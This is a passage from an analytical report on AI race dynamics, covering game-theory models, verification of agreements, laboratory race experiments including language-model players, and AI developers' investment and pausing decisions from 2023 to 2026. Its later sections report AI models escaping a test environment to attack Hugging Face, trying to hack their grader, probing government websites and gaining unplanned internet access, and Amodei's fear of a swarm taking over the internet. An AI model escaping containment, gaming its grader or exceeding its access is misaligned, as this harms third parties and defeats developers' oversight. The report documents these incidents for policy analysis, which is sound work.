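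Distrust makes it harder for competitors to stop. In a simplified version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each rational firm would like to stop immediately if its rival did, but suspects that the rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and a larger improvement can restore it.

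Violations are hard to detect in practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors cannot ignore small data centres, because better algorithms get more capability from the same chips and developers can link several small sites to train one large model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that a violator could delay the visible effects by using its AI only internally, for instance to do AI research. It says that whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip would probably remain useful even if training is spread over many sites.

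Research is harder to monitor than large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, an amount too small for any known method to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to reach the frontier, which would make it easier to find. Scher lists 28 possible checks, including full-time auditors inside AI companies, like the inspectors the United States has stationed at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher informally guesses that a legal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

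Firms could allow for some hidden work by agreeing to go more slowly than safety research permits. In the pacing example, if a firm could secretly add a tenth of full speed, the agreed speed should be 0.4 instead of 0.5. An honest firm would then value pacing at 9.1 years of current profit instead of 10. At a hazard of 6%, racing would be worth at least as much, so even this small margin for cheating would eliminate the gain from cooperating.

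## What experiments show about races of unknown length and danger

Theories of racing assume that competitors work out their best choice and make it. Researchers can't rerun the AI race with different beliefs about the capability ceiling to check this, but they have paid people to play small games with similar incentives.

### A race that can end at any time

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online as rival companies. In each round, each player chooses between safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split them. An unsafe choice also earns 1.4 points more than a safe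 one, whatever the rival does.

Unsafe choices risk a setback that wipes out all of a player's points. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback. Its probability is the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race if neither player ever changes course.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
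|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

At the 10% level, unsafe development is better whatever the rival does. At the two higher levels, the players are in a coordination game and do best if both stay safe. But players can change course, and a single unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. Even at the 90% level, that one round carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected score from 59 to about 99.

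Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The researchers had planned to test whether people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and they were not. A measure of each person's willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either. The 10% level, which the researchers added later, did produce somewhat more unsafe play than the other two. (One figure caption has this the wrong way round, but the regressions and the discussion agree.)

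The best predictor of a player's next move was the rival's last move. If a player had just chosen safe and the race was about level, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe next. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and that increase could be due to chance.

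The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safe, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, a result that barely reached statistical significance. After a player's own unsafe move, being behind was estimated to lower those odds. The rules may also explain part of the effect, because a player who expects to lose can earn the extra points for unsafe development without risking a setback. A developer that is behind in a race towards a shared catastrophe would still be exposed to that catastrophe.

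Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. Their results fit that advice but can't confirm it, because there was no comparison group of players without a rival.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

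Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns. People produced all of them, while Claude Opus 5's games all fell into only two. Claude chose unsafe in nearly every round at the 10% level and almost never at the 90% level, whereas people were far less sensitive to the danger. Claude's choices were close to those recommended in the table for two players who can count on each other to make the same choice.

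GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average, choosing unsafe 54% of the time, but for different reasons. The rival's last move had 7% of the weight in a statistical model predicting GPT-5.4-nano's choices, compared with 48% for people. Changing the instructions to describe the company's executive as very risk-seeking instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how an AI system would advise a company or government in a real race.

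It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22%. It was not one of the seven models, which may have done better.

Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five, and unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. This is only weak evidence against the theories in which crowded races are more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs.

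### A disaster threshold that nobody can locate

Players in this race know how much risk each unsafe step adds, but AI developers don't know at what level of capability a catastrophe becomes possible, or whether they will reach a capability ceiling first. Experiments on climate cooperation resemble this problem more closely.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed group targets and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

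Eight of ten groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold was 150 chips, and all ten did when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. No group avoided it when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, whether or not the loss was also uncertain. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups proposed a higher target than when they knew the threshold (166 chips instead of 152) but bought about half as many chips (77 instead of 151).

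The reason is how much one more chip is worth to its buyer. If a group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, one more saves its buyer €15. If the loss is uncertain but averages €15, the chip is worth the same on average, so the buyer should still pay €1 for it. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and every chip also earns the buyer €0.05, for a total of €0.20. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, but its buyer pays €1 for it and gets back only €0.20.

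Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is *X*, a chip costs *c* and each chip earns its buyer *b*, cooperation can be stable only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

X/(c − b) = 15/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with ten groups for each of five ranges. The results in the table's first and last rows match those from 2012, so the two papers probably report the same groups for those rows.

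| Possible thresholds | Value of the last €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. In the third row, where a chip was no longer worth its price to the buyer, every group failed.

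Buying chips in these experiments corresponds to an AI developer giving up speed or paying for safety work. Doubt about whether AGI is possible can restrain a race, but these experiments suggest that doubt about where the danger begins encourages one, because each developer can hope that its next step will not be the one that crosses into danger. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model avoid this problem because they know exactly where their safety threshold is.

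A larger possible loss can keep cooperation stable under more uncertainty. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the formula would allow a range of 158 chips, so cooperation could be stable even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. The loss from a worldwide catastrophe would be far larger relative to the cost of restraint than €15 is to a €1 chip, so states that take it seriously might cooperate despite great uncertainty. A company is less likely to cooperate, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

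### When even the odds are unknown

Barrett and Dannenberg's students knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) withheld that information too in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*. They put 300 students into groups of six and gave each student €40 to keep or contribute over ten rounds. If a group's contributions fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90% of the money they had kept.

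All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. When the threshold could be anywhere from €0 to €240 with known odds, only two groups in ten contributed €120. In the most uncertain version, a student in another room who did not know the purpose set the odds by spreading 50 balls over the possible thresholds however they liked. No group reached €120, and totals ranged from €26 to €118.

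Of these experiments, this one comes closest to real ignorance about a ceiling. A threshold of €0 would mean the group was safe without contributing, much as developers would be safe from a worldwide catastrophe if a ceiling kept AI below the decisive level. Students in all versions proposed similar targets, but the contributions of those facing the most uncertainty depended heavily on how the others began. The group that ended with €26 had contributed €6 in the first round, and the one that ended with €118 had contributed €14. If AI developers behave similarly, visible early restraint could matter more than a shared target.

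Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated this game with 240 people and known odds. Groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster 90% of the time. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, the average chance of avoiding disaster was 42%. These groups contributed $101 on average, close to the best joint target of about $107, which gives only a 44% chance of safety, so their lower success rate was mostly not a failure to cooperate. The collapse in Barrett and Dannenberg's games therefore depends partly on their payoffs, which made complete safety worth buying for the group, and perhaps on having only one round.

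Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not help, but a range of $108 to $132 raised the chance of avoiding disaster to 61%. With ten groups in each condition, that improvement could be luck. Better tests for dangerous AI capabilities might similarly do little for cooperation until they are quite precise. Vague warnings may still be better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people cooperated more when facing an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold.

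### Followers who do not give up

In models of patent races, a firm that falls slightly behind should sometimes quit at once. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) tested this with 94 people in 470 races. In each round, a player can buy one point for 0.2, two points for 0.8, or nothing. If both players invest, each gets an extra point. The first to reach 16 points wins a prize of 20, and players who tie share it.

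In theory, tied players should both invest at the high level. Once the gap is two points or more, the follower should stop investing and the leader should drop to the low level. The table shows what players did at small gaps.

| Gap in points | Follower invests nothing | Follower invests at the high level | Leader invests at the high level |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 44% |
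| 4 | 53% | 31% | 51% |
| Theory | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Followers who kept competing rarely won, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Their persistence also forced leaders to keep spending. In the longer races, players who began two points apart wasted 20% of the value they could have earned together, although theory predicts no waste. Players who began level wasted 27%, less than the predicted 38%, because one of them often pulled ahead and the competition eased. Followers usually gave up only when they were at least five points behind, almost a third of the race.

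If AI developers are as stubborn as the players, a small lead will not let the leader slow down. A developer that races now so that it can be more cautious later may need a much larger lead than it would in theory. However, the players' choices moved closer to the theory in the second half of each session, after they had practised. AI developers have no practice races, but they can hire people to analyse their position, so it is hard to say which half better predicts their behaviour.

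### What the laboratory leaves out

The stakes in these games were small. Students in Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment earned about €13 on average, and players in the patent races earned about 29 Canadian dollars. People might think harder about danger if the future of their company or country were at stake, though they would also have more to gain by winning. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race also decided alone and had two minutes for each choice, whereas companies and states decide through boards, investors and ministries.

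None of these games combines a race with a shared catastrophe. In the AI race game, a setback harms only the player who took the risk. In the threshold games, everyone suffers the disaster, but nobody wins a prize for being ahead. Real developers face both the rewards of being ahead and the risk of a shared catastrophe, so cooperation could be harder for them than for players in either kind of game.

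The largest difference is that players in the AI race game know the chance that it will end, so they learn nothing about how much longer it will last when it continues for another round. Developers who don't know the chance of their race ending learn from each year that passes. Suppose they think the chance is equally likely to be 5% or 35% a year, an average of 20%. If the race is still going after five years, they should give the lower rate a probability of 87%, and the average falls to about 9%. They should then expect a much longer race, which makes caution more rewarding in Han and colleagues' simulations. An experiment with a fixed 20% chance cannot show whether people would make that adjustment or keep copying their rivals.

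## How AI developers behaved as expectations about scaling changed

Unlike players in laboratory games, who know the rules and usually the odds, AI companies know neither. Since 2023, they have had to respond five times to news that changed expectations about scaling. The theory predicts that doubt about scaling will delay investments that a developer can't undo. A rival's success should lead developers who had doubted it was possible to spend more. Stronger belief in progress could lead to either racing or restraint, depending on how much danger a developer thinks speed would add.

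Capital spending is the easiest response to measure, because listed companies must report it. The table shows purchases of property and equipment, in billions of dollars, from the annual reports of four of the largest data-centre builders.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 |
| Microsoft (year to June) | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 |
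| Meta | 31 | 27 | 37 | 70 |
| Total | 150 | 140 | 217 | 358 |

These totals include offices and warehouses as well as data centres. They also lag behind companies' decisions, because data centres take so long to build. The spending plans that companies announce each quarter are a better guide to how they responded to particular news.

### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. No leading developer announced a pause.

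In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the letter lacked technical detail. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, and that the era of ever-larger models was probably ending. OpenAI may therefore have met the letter's main request for a time without agreeing to it. Outside observers may be unable to tell whether a developer is pausing for safety or has no larger model ready to train.

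The four companies spent 7% less in 2023 than in 2022, but this is weak evidence of their view of AI, because Amazon was cutting back on warehouses after the pandemic and Meta was cutting costs generally. Microsoft, which had just made a large new investment in OpenAI, spent more.

The letter may have had more effect on what developers promised. In May, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI made its pledge of 20% of its computing power in July. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both companies set out safeguards they would need once their models reached certain dangerous capabilities, and said they would hold back development without them.

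These policies resemble real options because they let a developer continue at full speed while the danger looked distant and postpone the expensive decision until it knew more. But a developer that writes its own policy can also rewrite it when it has to decide.

### Diminishing returns in late 2024

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall". Both men had a commercial interest in their claims, since Sutskever's company was betting on different methods and Altman was raising money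 for larger data centres.

Developers responded by turning to reasoning models. OpenAI had released its first in September 2024 and announced a much stronger one, o3, in December, and competitors soon produced their own. OpenAI eventually released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Altman said it would be the company's last model without reasoning.

Doubts about pretraining did not reduce investment. In January 2025, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year, and Meta announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025, at least 50% more than in 2024.

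The theory can explain this. Reasoning models need a lot of computing power to answer questions, so a data centre would keep much of its value even if larger pretraining runs stopped producing worthwhile gains. As in the two-outcome example, that removes much of the reason to wait, at least for developers who believe they can sell the answers.

Safety work did not grow with this spending. In May 2024, OpenAI broke up the team responsible for its 2023 pledge, and people familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received the promised computing power. This happened six months before the reports about Orion, so doubts about scaling were probably not the reason.

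### DeepSeek's release in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek said the computing for the final training run of R1's base model cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips.

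Developers drew the opposite conclusion. Altman called R1 impressive and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource when it becomes cheaper to use. Amodei argued in an essay that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the existing trend, and that companies would spend the savings from cheaper training on better models. Meta kept to its spending plan. In early February, Alphabet said it planned to spend $75 billion that year, and by October it expected to spend more than $91 billion.

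OpenAI's decision to bring releases forward fits a fear of preemption better than Choi's "If you can do that, why not me?" effect. OpenAI already knew that reasoning models worked, because it had built the first ones. It learned from R1 that a rival was closer than many had thought, which should increase the fear of preemption. Choi's effect probably mattered more to smaller developers, who could now copy a method that DeepSeek had published.

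R1 can't explain most of the growth in spending either. Microsoft, Meta, and OpenAI and its partners had all announced their plans before Nvidia's shares fell. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, the day after R1 came out, so they could hardly have planned it in response.

Competition also affected safety practice that spring. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. In April OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race tended to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so, and the revision allowed OpenAI to respond in a similar way under certain conditions. Neither company attributed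 its decision to DeepSeek, and competition from American rivals was an equally good reason to hurry.

### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of expectation. Many users found it disappointing, and some missed the older GPT-4o so much that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Critics took the reception as proof that scaling had stopped working.

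GPT-5 was a poor test of that claim. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train it than GPT-4.5, so it showed little about what a larger run would achieve. OpenAI also had stronger unreleased models. In July it had announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Outsiders who lowered *p* in August were therefore reacting to a released product, while OpenAI's managers could also see the company's unreleased research.

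A week after the launch, Altman told journalists that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. He could have believed both if he expected other companies to bear the losses. That autumn, OpenAI signed very large agreements with Oracle, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, and by November Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all raised their spending plans in October. Early in 2026, Amazon said it would spend about $200 billion that year, and Alphabet said it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion.

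As a precaution, OpenAI added safeguards to the reasoning version of GPT-5 and treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry, though the company had no firm evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 in May. Both companies released their models on schedule once the safeguards were in place.

### AI speeds up AI research

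At the start of 2026, developers seemed to be moving further from restraint. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for the company to control, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is the reasoning behind Tan's "saviour premium".

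By summer, AI was doing a large share of AI research. OpenAI said on 6 September that its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026). That figure measures the amount of work the agents do, not its usefulness. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produced a better measure after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Performance on open-ended tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues see the largest gap, may have improved less.

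Employees of AI companies were asking for a way to slow down before any company had slowed down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that progress could soon outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. It also described the prisoner's dilemma that many of these employees believed they were in, with each company under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

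OpenAI responded cautiously to the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Less than two months later, on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established", according to *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

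### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. The models escaped from the closed test environment onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to find material that would help them complete the test. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their models, but those models already had internet access, by design or by mistake.

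A second warning came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the attack. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. On 18 August the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it was using smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Many other jobs involving Astra were waiting for more secure computers, with safety research given priority.

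According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", in addition to the extra computing power needed for its new monitoring. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

The pause had little visible effect on the next product. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did have critical cyber capabilities and would need stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. Pachocki's call for slowdowns followed within three days. Altman had said in August that the pause would affect later releases, so it may have a larger effect on models that are not yet public.

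OpenAI paused training again in September. An Associated Press report published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), says the company did so hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October and attributed it instead to a research model that had gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

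### Why Amodei wanted to slow down in 2026 but not in 2023

Amodei (2026) made the fullest argument for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

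Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models have many of the faults researchers need to understand. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

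This argument depends less on *p*, the probability that there is no ceiling, than on how much a developer can learn by waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* was 0.4 in 2023 and is 0.6 now, and that if there is no ceiling, a year's delay would have lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points in 2023 and would lower it by 5 points now. The expected benefit of the delay rises from 0.08 points to 3 points, or about 37 times. The increase in *p* multiplies the benefit by only 1.5, while more productive safety research multiplies it by 25. A developer could therefore reject a pause in 2023 and support one in 2026 without changing its mind much about scaling.

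Amodei's account of 2023 is a little unfair to the letter, which did say how to use the pause. It called for laboratories and independent experts to agree on shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, and for governments to build up their ability to regulate. None of that required a model that could deceive people. Amodei now proposes, as a first step, placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Such a system might have been ready sooner if developers had begun work on it in 2023.

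His other two steps are shared limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to doing so. Altman, Hassabis and Musk expressed support for pacing, though this required little of them while nobody had agreed on a limit. Altman had already told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

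### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research.

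Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, to estimate that the six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of that time. Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is this small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so when pretraining starts, the company can use better methods than it had in November.

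The waiting period could matter more than the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how a waiting period would affect when superintelligence arrives. The table gives both sets of estimates, including those for the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require. For the waiting-period figures, Lifland assumes that developers observe the wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

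| Measure | Lifland's median delay | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---:|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| Longer waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days (60 days) |

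Gould and Bostock estimate that even the longer wait would gain only about four months, far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Because both estimates come from the same model, their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland is more positive about the waiting period, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China.

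Lifland's figure of two to three days and Amodei's figure of six weeks can both be right. If Anthropic releases the next Claude model six weeks late, it could lose a good part of its commercial lead while barely changing when AI becomes dangerous. The delay would then improve safety mainly through how Anthropic used the time, such as by making its model weights harder to steal.

Anthropic has not slowed its purchases of computing power to match. In its stock-market filing, published that same month, it disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments. A developer that expected a ceiling would want to avoid long commitments while it ran experiments that could settle the question. Anthropic's behaviour makes sense for a company with a high *p* that thinks the danger comes from training and using stronger models too soon, not from owning chips.

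### Did companies behave as the theory predicts?

The prediction about doubt fails, at least for the doubts that outsiders could see. Developers raised their spending plans after the disappointing reports of late 2024 and again after the reception of GPT-5. Three things may explain this: private evidence that progress was continuing, the additional use that reasoning models gave data centres, and each developer's fear of losing its place to a rival if it waited. The first would mean that *p* never fell inside the companies, so the prediction has not really been tested. The other two would mean that *p* fell but the value of waiting was too small to matter.

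Public statements can't settle which of these is right. A chief executive who is raising money has a reason to sound confident about scaling, whatever the company's internal results show. Large spending commitments are better evidence, because a company that didn't believe in scaling would expect to lose money on them. But some developers pass much of that risk to lenders and suppliers, which weakens this evidence too.

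There is some mild evidence that a rival's success leads developers to move faster and spend more. After R1, OpenAI hurried its releases and the large companies increased their spending. But spending by the four companies in the table rose by 55% in 2024, before R1, and by 65% in 2025, so a rival's success can explain at most a small part of the trend. Because spending kept rising, every episode after 2023 looks like a cause of higher spending, whatever the news was.

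Restraint appeared only in 2026, when insiders' belief in continued progress was at its strongest. This agrees with the models in which a higher *p* can favour restraint if the danger is large enough, and contradicts the simple view that a higher *p* always means more racing. But developers combined restraint with racing. OpenAI slowed some of its training but released GPT-6 Astra as soon as it had safeguards, while Anthropic delayed a training run but kept buying chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top" on safety, and that this encourages other companies to race too.

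### Competing explanations of the 2026 slowdown

Sceptics most often cite commercial advantage as the explanation. A leader benefits if everybody slows down, because its rivals then have less chance to overtake it. This could explain why Anthropic wants common limits, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. It explains a unilateral delay less well, because a leader that slows down alone gives up part of its lead. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the director of a non-profit, who warned that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down alone.

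OpenAI was also poorly placed to protect a lead. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) writes that OpenAI's revenue rose 18% from the previous quarter to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion. Some of the commenters Liu cites suspected that a safety pause could be used to hide a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders cannot tell whether that is the case. But OpenAI released a record-setting model two weeks after announcing the pause, which makes a general failure of its research unlikely.

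A shortage of computing power could also make a pause cheaper, because a developer can use the chips it takes off training to serve paying customers. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for Astra had used up its capacity. That demand came after the August pause, so it can't have caused that pause, but it may have made the September pause easier to accept. The monitoring is evidence against this explanation, since a company that merely wanted to save computing power would not add a safety system that uses so much of it.

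Public pressure was growing throughout. Lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill when OpenAI restricted work on Astra, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, and Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate. A company that expects regulation may slow down a little to influence the rules or avoid stricter ones. This probably affected how companies announced their decisions, and perhaps the decisions too. If OpenAI did stop training on 20 September, it stopped five days before disclosing its agents' behaviour on government websites, so the reaction to that news was not the cause. It could still have acted because it knew the news would come out.

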